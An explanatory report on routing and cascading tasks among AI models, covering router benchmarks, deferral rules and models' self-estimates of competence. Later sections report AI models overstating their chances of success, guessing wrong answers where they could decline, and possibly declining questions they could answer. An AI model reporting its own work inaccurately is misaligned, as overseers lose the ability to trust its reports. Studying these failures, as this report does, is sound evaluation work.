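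Jitkrittum and colleagues showed this with a general image classifier followed by a larger model specialising in dogs. They trained the specialist on all the dog pictures in a standard collection, but on only 4% or 2% of the other pictures. A threshold on the first model's confidence sent the specialist many pictures that weren't of dogs. Comparing the two models' confidence gave clearly better accuracy for the same number of deferrals. When the second model had been trained on every picture, the comparison added little.

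The first model's confidence is enough to decide which tasks to pass on if the tasks it is least confident about are also the ones that gain most from being passed on. This is true, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every task. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two situations, besides a specialist second model, in which low confidence may not mean a large gain. If some of the answers marked correct in the data are random, the first model has low confidence on those items, but the second can do no better. And if the mix of tasks changes after training, the change may affect the two models differently.

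Comparing both models' confidence requires running both, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, how much the second would help. The network did better than the confidence threshold in all three situations. But when the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the network did well on its training data and poorly on new pictures.

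An unconvincing first answer can also be a sign that the next model will do worse, since a question that is hard for one model may well be hard for another. Dekoninck and colleagues give an example in which the first model's confidence of 30% lowers the expected quality of the second from 0.8 to 0.6. Continuing would still gain 0.3 in quality, at a price of 2. If λ is 0.1, the price counts as only 0.2, so the cascade should continue. With the same confidence but a λ of 1, the price counts as 2 and the cascade should stop.

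In a longer cascade, the layer must also consider the models after the next one, since the next model may be poor at a task that a later one does well. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold is optimal only when the estimates for later models do not depend on the individual task. They compared strategies on SWE-Bench, a set of real software faults for models to repair, using a score that averages quality over a range of budgets. With ten models, a threshold cascade scored 38.5% and their improved cascade scored 53.2%. A version that could also skip models and change their order scored 54.2%.

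The threshold did badly there because the check on each repair returned only pass or fail. Any threshold either accepts the first attempt or keeps trying models until a repair passes, which means paying for all ten models on faults that none of them can repair. The check was also unusually reliable because it used the benchmark's own tests. On question sets without a reliable check, the most flexible strategy beat the best alternative by little or nothing.

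### Should the hardest tasks be escalated?

Suppose the company can escalate only one task in five from module A to the stronger module B. The benefit of escalating a task is B's chance of success minus A's. A is most likely to fail on the hardest fifth of tasks, but that justifies escalating them only if B's lead over A keeps growing as tasks get harder.

Under the Rasch model, it doesn't. If the stronger module has ability θ₁ and the weaker one θ₂, the gain from escalating a task of difficulty d is

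gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

The function σ is steepest at zero, and its slope falls off equally on both sides. The gain peaks where its two terms have the same slope, which happens when d is equally far from both abilities, at d = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2.

Suppose B's ability is 2 and A's is 0, the same gap as in the earlier example. At d = 1, midway between the two abilities, B has a 73.1% chance of being right and A has a 26.9% chance, a gain of 46 percentage points. At d = 5, B has a 4.7% chance and A has 0.7%. B is seven times as likely to be right, but the gain is only 4 points. An easy task with d = −3 gives the same small gain, because both modules will probably succeed. If an error costs 100, escalating to B saves an average of 46 at d = 1 but only about 4 at d = 5, which is less than B's extra price of 9.

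Wang, White and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They ranked 800 test questions by the share of 26 models that failed them, then escalated one fifth of the questions at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Escalating the second-hardest fifth gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth, with a 3-point margin of error.

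Even so, Wang and colleagues argue that a router should escalate the hardest questions. They believe that users would want the more capable model to try even a question that no model can solve, and would go to that model themselves if they knew that a weaker one had answered. They offer no evidence from users for this judgement, and they treat escalation as optional. One reason to escalate is that marking answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for partly useful answers. If module B finds the amendment but fails to work out the exit fee, it has still saved the lawyer some work.

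The same rule can justify escalation when the stakes are high. If an error costs 5,000, a gain of 4 points is worth about 200, far more than B's extra price. Whether to escalate also depends on who receives the task. If the lawyer has an ability of 6 on the same scale, the midpoint between A and the lawyer is 3, and escalating a task with d = 5 gains 72 points. A task that is too hard for either model may therefore be well worth sending to a person.

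A handoff may be required even when its expected benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks. If a company's policy requires a lawyer to read every termination notice, the coordinating layer should treat that as a fixed condition and weigh benefits against drawbacks only for the remaining choices.

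## Judging competence from the request alone

Every rule for passing on a task needs an estimate of each module's chance of success. A router has to estimate this from the request, usually using a record of how each module did on past requests.

### How a router forms its estimate

One method is to estimate each module's chance of success from its success rate on similar past requests. To find these, the router turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Suppose the ten past requests closest to the employee's question about the cleaners concern cleaning rotas and office supplies. Module A got nine of them right and the contract-law model got six, so the router estimates 90% and 60% and chooses A. These estimates can mislead because the old requests share a topic with the new one but don't need the same skill.

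A router can also sort requests into categories and give each category to one module. Wang and colleagues describe one such router, the vLLM Semantic Router, in which a small language model assigns each request to a user-defined category. The request then goes to the model with the highest measured accuracy in that category. This method uses a table of pass rates directly, but it treats easy and hard requests in a category alike.

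Developers can instead train a predictor that estimates each module's chance of success from the request. Its input may be the request's words, its embedding, or the internal activity of a language model that reads the request without answering it. With enough examples, a predictor could learn that "drop" followed by a supplier's name usually means ending a contract. The router then weighs estimated quality against estimated cost, for instance by Dekoninck and colleagues' budget rule. Some routers also predict the length of each answer, because providers charge by the token.

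When no program can check the answers, a router can be trained on human preferences instead. People compare two models' answers to the same request, and the router learns to predict which model they would prefer. RouteLLM, a framework for training routers that choose between two models, works this way. But an employee might well prefer a confident reply that leaving is free to a hesitant one that mentions a possible fee, even if there is a fee.

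A language model can also act as the router, reading the request and a short description of each module, then picking one. This needs no graded examples, and a capable model could work out that "dropping the cleaners" means ending a contract. But it may pick the wrong module if the descriptions are inaccurate or incomplete.

Some commercial routers rely on other evidence. OpenRouter is a marketplace for models from many suppliers. According to Wang and colleagues, its router classifies each request and then favours the models that OpenRouter's users called most often for such tasks in the past seven days. Popularity may reflect price or habit as much as competence. OrcaRouter learns while in use by trying models on live requests and increasingly favouring those with the best combination of quality, price, speed and reliability.

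None of these methods can use information that the request leaves out. An employee at another company, where the cleaning contract has no amendment, could type exactly the same question, and module A would answer it correctly. A router that reads only the words has to give both requests the same estimate. If A is right at 60% of the companies where employees ask this question, the router's best estimate is 60%, even though A's chance of being right may be close to 100% at some companies and close to zero at others.

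### Cloudflare's and Microsoft's routers

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a router on September 30, 2026, as part of its AI Gateway service. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that rates the complexity of each request so that the router can balance expected output quality against token price. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

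A request's stakes are separate from its complexity. "When does the cleaners' contract end?" and "Shall I send the cleaners their notice?" may be equally easy to answer, but a mistake on the second could be far more expensive. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how well judging from the request alone works in long agent sessions. By the fortieth step, the request might just be "send the file", which doesn't show that the file is a termination letter.

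Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, describes how the company's router chooses among more than 40 models. The router first removes models that can't serve the request at all. If the employee attaches a photograph of the contract, for instance, only models that accept images remain. The router then reads the request, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, and estimates how well each remaining model would answer. The customer sets whether the final choice should favour quality, cost or a balance of the two.

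Switching models in the middle of a long conversation can make the next step slower and more expensive, because the current model can often reuse its earlier processing while a new one has to start from the beginning. Microsoft's router may therefore keep the current model if its estimated quality is comparable to that of the alternatives, though this feature is still in preview. Each response identifies the model that produced it, so developers can trace an agent's work step by step.

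Reading the whole conversation matters because the latest message can be a poor guide to the work it starts. In an example from LiteLLM, a software gateway to models from different suppliers, a user asks for a plan to redesign part of an application and then replies, "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that receives only the reply may label it simple and send the whole redesign to a weak model. LiteLLM's language-model classifier can now use earlier messages, but its rule-based classifier still can't.

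### A test of six commercial routers

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 questions, 100 from each of eight categories: programming, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, factual questions, office work, tool use, and a very difficult academic exam. The questions came from 17 benchmarks by the paper's count, although its table lists 18. For each question, they recorded which model the router chose, then ran that model themselves and marked the answer, so that the figures for accuracy and cost were comparable. They also ran a fixed set of 26 models on the questions to find the best baseline.

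That baseline chose randomly between two models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5 at a high effort setting. Gemini was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. If Opus costs 100 per question, Gemini costs 4, and sending a random quarter of the questions to Opus and the rest to Gemini costs an average of 28. This mix should be 1.2 points less accurate than Opus alone. A router with the same average cost therefore has to be within 1.2 points of Opus's accuracy to match random choice.

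None of the 14 settings beat the random mix at the same cost. Thirteen were significantly worse, and the vLLM router's result was within the margin of error.

| Router | How it chooses | Settings | Accuracy compared with the random mix (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | Most accurate model in each category | 1 | −1.0 |
| Nadir | Two or three tiers, by estimated performance and cost | 2 | −1.4 and −1.8 |
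| Microsoft Azure | Estimated quality of each model's answer | 2 | −2.2 and −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | Estimated performance and cost | 2 | −4.1 and −8.8 |
| OpenRouter | Popularity for that type of task | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 |
| OrcaRouter | Learning from live requests | 1 | −10.5 |

The cheapest setting, one of OpenRouter's, cost $9.54 per thousand questions. For that price, the random mix got about 81% right. The most expensive setting, Nadir's router with two tiers, cost $119.87 and got 81.1% right.

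Gemini 3.7 Flash had come out less than two weeks before the test, and some routers did not offer it yet. To check whether this explained the result, Wang and colleagues limited the random mix to models that each router could use, but still no router beat it.

Wang and colleagues all work for Fastino Labs, a company in the field, and their paper presents their own router. They report that it did not beat the random mix either, which makes a bias in their favour less likely. Some of the comparisons are imperfect. The vLLM router has no mechanism for saving money, but it had the advantage of training on Wang and colleagues' data. Nadir let customers choose only among four Claude models. The routers received each question as a single message without tool definitions, so the test did not cover features that depend on a longer conversation. The test took place in late August, before Cloudflare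 released its router and before the changes that Microsoft announced in November.

### Four patterns behind the results

To look for reasons, Wang and colleagues compared each router's choices with the difficulty of the questions. They used a measure called γ, calculated over every pair of questions that differ both in difficulty and in the ability of the chosen model. It is 1 if the harder question always goes to the stronger model, −1 if it always goes to the weaker one, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. No setting scored above 0.20, a result Wang and colleagues call difficulty blindness. This is not necessarily a fault, because sending the hardest questions to stronger models can waste money.

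The second pattern is length reversal. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder (γ = 0.52), so a router that responds to difficulty should usually send them to stronger models. In five settings, however, they tended to go to cheaper models. This can improve a router's results because every correct answer counts the same but long answers cost more. When Wang and colleagues escalated the 20% of questions with the shortest answers, overall accuracy was 59.5%, only 1.6 points lower than when they escalated the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price.

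In semantic matching, a router identifies where a question comes from and sends nearly everything from that source to one model. If the mathematics questions in its training data were mostly hard, it may learn to send all mathematics to the strongest model, including simple sums. Within each source, most routers' choices were not clearly related to difficulty. A company's router could similarly send every message mentioning a contract to the contract-law model, even a request for the supplier's phone number.

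The last pattern, roster suboptimality, is a poor choice of models to route among. OrcaRouter used 96 different models for the 800 questions. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that a large pool helps by matching models of intermediate strength to questions of intermediate difficulty, or by including models that are good at different things. Even when given each question's exact difficulty, a router with two models was at most one point less accurate than one with the best larger pool. A statistical model that allowed for specialisation predicted the answers only slightly better than one that gave each model a single ability.

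The routers most likely lost to random choice because of their poor choice of models. Difficulty blindness, length reversal and semantic matching can all be good strategies when the score depends only on accuracy and cost, as it did in this comparison. A router with hundreds of models can lose just by using ones that are worse than Gemini or cost more for the same accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether better routing helps once a company has chosen good models. They trained a difficulty predictor on the internal activity of a 27-billion-parameter language model as it read each question. Questions with predicted difficulty above a threshold went to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The router sent harder questions to the stronger model, but it was no more accurate than the random mix at any budget. Gemini was nearly as good as Opus, so choosing well between them could improve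 accuracy very little.

### When there is something to gain

A router can improve accuracy more when the models get different questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this possible gain for 15 models on 480 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 92.3% right. An oracle router, which always picks a model that is right if there is one, would have got 96.7%, so a router could have added at most 4.4 percentage points to Opus's score. All 15 models got the remaining 3.3% wrong.

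Chen tried four routers and found that none reliably captured any of the possible gain. The simplest used word frequencies and the subject of the question, and captured 9%. The margin of error ran from −67% to 50%, so the true figure could easily be zero. A stronger predictor of each model's success captured −9%, slightly worse than using Opus for everything. A third router, trained to name the best model directly, captured −127%, which means it lost more accuracy than the oracle router would have gained.

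The fourth router was a language model, GPT-5-mini, which read each question and a summary of every model's strengths. It chose the single best model for every question and so captured none of the gain. This choice is sensible if the summaries show that one model is the strongest overall but don't indicate which questions it will get wrong. But the company then pays for an extra model call on every request, even though the decision never changes.

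Chen concludes that when good models disagree, the question contains little information about which one will be right. The three trained routers may also have had too few examples, since 480 questions is a small set. But when Wang and colleagues tested their difficulty predictor on questions from a category missing from its training data, ten times as many training examples made it no better at ranking the questions within a source.

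### A router that always chose the smallest model

A router can also fail by learning which choice is most often right and making it every time. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers to choose among the four Gemma 4 models, labelling each of 12,000 general instructions with the cheapest model that had earned full marks on it. The label was the smallest model for 79.3% of the instructions.

On 3,000 new instructions, the three routers agreed with the label between 79.27% and 79.40% of the time. Choosing the smallest model every time would have agreed with it 79.3% of the time. Two routers never correctly picked any other model. The third, a small language model that Garg and Sagtani trained on the full text of the instructions, identified 3.6% of the cases that needed the second-largest model and none that needed any other model larger than the smallest.

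To check whether the routers were using the instructions at all, Garg and Sagtani replaced the facts about each instruction with random numbers. In another control, they shuffled the labels, which broke any connection between an instruction and the right model. In both cases a router still scored 79.30%. It could get this score by always choosing the smallest model, which was the most common label.

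The collapse did the most harm on questions that differed from the training data. The router's accuracy was 78.7% on general instructions but 39.2% on medical questions, where Garg and Sagtani put the achievable level at about 83%. It sent 621 questions to a model too weak for them and only one to a model stronger than necessary. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive. The smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

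Garg and Sagtani then changed the training so that mistakes on the rarer labels counted for more. This stopped the collapse, and the new router chose all four models. They take this as evidence that routers can learn the task, but the evidence is weak. The router correctly identified 47%, 13%, 9% and 55% of the instructions that needed each model, from smallest to largest. That is an average of 31%, compared with 25% for choosing at random. Garg and Sagtani also make a more practical suggestion, which is to detect medical and other knowledge-heavy questions first and send those to a larger model by default.

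### Routers that overpay

Routers can also overuse the most expensive model. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied routers with a limit on the price of each request. On RouterBench, a set of stored answers from 11 models, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4 once the limit was high enough to allow it. An ideal router, which always picks the best model for a request and the cheapest one when several tie, would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of requests.

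It was often possible to overpay. On three of the four collections that Lai and colleagues used, at least 93% of requests had two or more equally good options at different prices. Answers in the fourth were graded on a finer scale, so exact ties were rare and the figure was 14%.

To see why the routers chose the expensive option, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into its average over all requests and an adjustment for the particular request. When two models would do equally well, one type of router gave the more expensive model the higher score 97.6% of the time. With the averages alone, the rate was 98.6%. With the adjustments alone, it was about 50%, as it would be if the router chose at random. Two other types, one based on similar past requests and one trained to rank models, showed the same pattern.

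Suppose someone asks about a broken printer, and modules A and B would both give the right answer. B is the better model overall, so the router estimates a 93% chance of success for B and 90% for A. If both are under the price limit and the router picks the higher estimate, it sends the request to B. With the prices used earlier, 1 for A and 10 for B, and an error cost of 100, the price plus the expected error cost is 11 for A and 17 for B. A router that included price in its decision would choose A.

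Removing the averages is a poor solution because B is better on many requests. Lai and colleagues found that removing them often led routers to choose models that gave worse answers. They propose EquiRouter, a router that learns to rank models by quality where the difference matters and by price where quality is about the same. In their tests, it saved money while keeping quality competitive.

The collapsed router and the overpaying ones made opposite choices, but both relied heavily on general facts about the models and too little on the request. Garg and Sagtani's labels rewarded the cheapest adequate model, so their router learned to choose the cheapest. The overpaying routers had learned which models were strongest, and nothing led them to choose a cheaper one under the limit.

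### Why other results look better

The best-known early results were much more encouraging. According to Garg and Sagtani, FrugalGPT (2023) matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, and RouteLLM more than halved costs on standard benchmarks. But FrugalGPT is a cascade, which checks a model's answer before deciding whether to call another, so its savings are not evidence that a router can judge competence from the request alone.

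Recent commercial results are also favourable. InfoQ reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, its router had a success rate ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's at a third of the cost. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its router's highest-quality mode satisfies users more than Claude Fable does and costs 68% less. Cursor trained the router on developers' real work, and the router bases its decisions on the recent conversation as well as the current request.

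Cloudflare and Cursor each compare their router with a single expensive model. That comparison can't separate the benefit of good routing from that of having a cheap model in the pool. In Wang and colleagues' test, a company could have cut costs by 96% and lost only 1.6 points by replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, without any router. Cloudflare's loss of ten points for a saving of two thirds is unimpressive by comparison, although it used a different benchmark and a newer Opus. Cursor's result is stronger evidence for routing, because its router scored higher on satisfaction than the expensive model. But satisfaction may also depend on speed, and Cursor does not compare its router with a random mix of models.

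LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* does include a suitable control. It compares two routers over three Gemini models with a shuffled version that costs the same but ignores which request needs which model. One router matches requests by meaning, and the other scores their complexity with fixed rules. Both cost about 58% less than using the strongest model for everything. The meaning-based router got 82 of 90 checkable answers right and did significantly better than the shuffled version. The rule-based router got 71 right, which was not significantly better than the shuffled version. This is a company's test of its own product, but it is evidence that a router can sometimes get useful information from the request.

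The pool of models matters as much as the baseline. Wang and colleagues found that on an older collection with more varied models, routing by the source of the question worked better than routing by difficulty. In Garg and Sagtani's results, an AI judge gave Llama 3.1 70B full marks on 81.0% of academic questions and 76.2% of HumanEval programming problems, while the second-largest Gemma got full marks on 54.5% and 98.2%. On an equal mix of the two, a router that recognised only the category of each question would average 89.6%, against 78.6% for Llama alone and 76.4% for Gemma alone.

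But much of that advantage may come from the marking. When Garg and Sagtani checked option letters instead of using the judge, the same Gemma got 77.0% of academic questions right. Its average would then be 87.6%, only two points below the router's, unless the change also raised Llama's score. A company could build a router to exploit a difference between models that comes mainly from how its judge marks answers.

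Results also depend on how researchers count costs. Wang and colleagues first charged each router for the actual length of every answer. Under this method, a router that assigned all questions from the same source to the same model beat random choice at the two lowest budgets. The advantage disappeared when they charged each model's average price instead. Much of it had come from using expensive models on questions with short answers. Those savings are real if the company's own requests follow the same pattern, but they don't show that the router can recognise a task too hard for the cheap model. A full account should also include the cost of running the router and switching models during a conversation.

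Finally, a router usually does better on requests like those in its training data. For Wang and colleagues' difficulty predictor, γ between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.59 on familiar categories and 0.12 on unfamiliar ones. Familiarity may also have helped the vLLM router, which had trained on the same eight categories as the test and came closest to the random mix. Cursor has a similar advantage, since its users keep sending the kind of programming work its router has learned from.

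A company's own requests are the best test of a router. The company could send a few hundred of them through the router, grade the answers, and record how many requests go to each module. It could then send the same number to each module, chosen at random, and grade those answers too. If the random assignment gives equally good answers for the same money, the router is not detecting which tasks are outside a module's competence.

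## What modules report about their own competence

A router estimates a module's chance of success from outside, but a coordinating layer can also ask the module for its own estimate. Before starting, module A might report an 80% chance of answering the question about the cleaners, which the layer could use to decide whether to assign it the question. During the work, A might lower its estimate when a search finds nothing, and the layer could stop it early. After finishing, A can report how likely its answer is to be right, and the layer can decide whether to send the answer to the employee. A can also report a decision instead of a number, by declining to answer or asking for help. All of these reports depend on the module's own account, unlike the signals that a layer can read from outputs or internal activity.

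### Confidence before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They told each model not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Each model also attempted every task separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before predicting.

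Every model was overconfident, predicting a higher success rate on average than it achieved. Most also had an AUROC above 0.5, so their predictions carried some information about which tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception, since the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would fail, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are several releases old.

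### Remembered failures

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, while declining cost nothing. Its earlier decisions, code and results stayed in its context. The tasks came from 271 that all the models could solve and 193 that none could. The experiment had 512 trials, one for each possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half of the tasks offered were solvable. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

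All the models remained overconfident, even after failing repeatedly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less confident but accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

Sonnet 3.5 must have profited by making better use of its existing ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, declining those it was less sure about. Its AUROC did not improve, so the ability itself did not get better. Accepting less work can't explain the profit on its own, because a model that declines contracts at random will still fail half of those it accepts, leaving its expected profit at zero.

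The models' decisions were approximately rational, given their own estimates. Each model accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a fairly consistent threshold, which could vary with its profit so far. From these thresholds, Barkan and colleagues worked out how each model valued gains and losses. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

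Here w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the model values it. If a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 60%, and we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then u(−1) must be −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which is why a small fall in confidence could make them decline many more contracts.

The mistakes came from the estimates. A model that estimates its chance of success on a task at 80% calculates an expected gain of 60 cents, but if its real chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average. The same problem affects the advisor arrangement, in which the weaker model decides when to ask for help. If module A wrongly estimates its chance of being right at 95%, it will have little reason to consult module B.

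The contracts may have made self-prediction look easier than it is in a coordinating layer. They left out the other 676 tasks, which some models could solve and others could not. A layer most needs good estimates for these tasks, because giving such a task to a different model can turn a failure into a success.

### Confidence during the work

Barkan and colleagues then tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 of the 500 software faults in SWE-Bench Verified. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per fault, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each fault. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on the faults they would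 go on to repair. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the other faults. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and a separate agent, built on the same model, estimate the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made estimates before the attempt, at three points during it, and after reading the finished repair. In a further condition, it had to look for bugs in the repair before giving its estimate. The table gives the average predicted success rate and the AUROC for each condition.

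| When the agent made its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the attempt | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
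| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work, but by about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 46 percentage points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones, so a layer that stopped work after a large fall would have stopped a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

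The two studies found confidence moving in opposite directions for Claude models. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent, but the models and tasks also differed. A company should not treat a change in confidence as a warning until it has checked what such changes mean for its own modules.

### Confidence after finishing

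In predictions made after an attempt, Gemini had the largest gap between predicted and actual success (77% against 22%). Across all three models and all methods, 62% of predictions for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of predictions for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%. A layer that relied on these predictions would therefore accept many bad repairs and reject few good ones.

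Reading the finished repair did not seem to help. All three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt than after it, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. One task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified not knowing the setting's exact name as the main risk. After reading a repair that looked sound, it gave 82%, but the repair failed. However, four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first tool call.

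Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it correctly found that a later step would still leave out the required field. This kind of review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

For GPT, however, the bug search lowered estimates by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones. That made the average more realistic but did not help separate good repairs from bad. Estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones for Claude (16 points versus 8) and Gemini (18 versus 5), so the search may have uncovered real evidence of failure, but neither difference was statistically significant.

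Agreement between models was not a reliable check either. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those.

### Guessing or declining to answer

A model that does not know a fact can guess or admit that it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis now runs in an updated version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as

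wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October.

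Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures show roughly what each model does with 100 questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 include any answers its fallback model gave when a safeguard was triggered.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
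| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable but leaves fewer errors for the layer to catch. If the harm from a wrong answer is more than about three times the benefit of a right one, Carbon is the better choice of the two, even if the questions it declines go unanswered. Its advantage may be larger if the layer can pass those questions to another module.

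A low rate is not evidence of competence. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the older version of the test was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, since a model may have learned something false, and the test can't identify guesses that turn out to be right.

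The rate can change with a model's settings and between releases. Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate. On the updated questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% and its successor's was 59%. A company that relies on a module to decline questions should therefore test it again after every update.

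### The argument from missing skill

One argument against trusting self-reports is that judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. If module A has not learned that a later amendment can override the main contract, it will probably give the wrong answer about the cleaners and have no basis for reporting low confidence in it. A's reports would then be least reliable on tasks outside its competence, where the layer needs them most.

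Kaddour and colleagues found high confidence on failed attempts, which fits this argument. They also cite earlier research in which models often did worse after trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

But most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested could recognise some of their own failures. Their AUROC was above 0.5, which is what a module would score if it were as confident about its failures as about its successes. Argon can also recognise many of its failures. Out of every 100 questions, it does not get 52 right, but it gives a wrong answer to only about two of those. It may achieve this partly by declining questions that it could answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the older version of the test, Argon got five percentage points fewer right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a much weaker model overall.

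A module can often recognise what it lacks without being able to supply it, which weakens the argument. Someone who can't read Spanish can still tell that a contract is in Spanish. Similarly, the agent that estimated a 45% chance on the dark-mode task did not know the setting's name, but it identified the name as the main risk. The argument is stronger when nothing points to the gap. For example, Module A can't report that it is missing an amendment if no document it has read mentions one.

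If self-judgement came with skill, more capable models should also be better at it. Barkan and colleagues found this trend among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect overconfidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring self-reports altogether.

### Correcting a biased report

Suppose module A answers 200 contract questions and the lawyer grades the answers. A gave 95% confidence to 100 answers, of which 80 were right, and 85% to the other 100, of which 40 were right. The layer can now treat 95% confidence from A as an 80% chance of being right, and 85% confidence as a 40% chance.

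The correction changes what the layer does with new questions of the same kind. Suppose module B has an 85% chance of being right on any of them and costs 10 per question, while an error costs 100. A has already answered, so the layer should pass a question to B only if B's chance of being right exceeds A's by more than 10 percentage points. If the layer takes A's confidence at face value, it will keep all 200 answers, of which 120 are right. With the correction, it keeps the answers marked 95% and passes the others to B, which raises the expected number of right answers to 165. Using B costs 1,000, but the 45 fewer errors save 4,500, for a net gain of 3,500.

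Now suppose A had given 90% confidence to all 200 answers, with the same 120 right. Correcting 90% to 60% doesn't help the layer pick out the wrong answers, so it does best by passing all 200 to B, twice as many as in the previous example. This costs 2,000 and prevents 50 errors, for a net gain of 3,000, which is less than before.

Kaddour and colleagues' results for GPT come close to this second case. They corrected GPT's estimates with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert each stated confidence into a probability. This reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search reduced it only to 0.30. But because the curve always rises, it keeps the estimates in the same order and can't improve their AUROC of 0.58.

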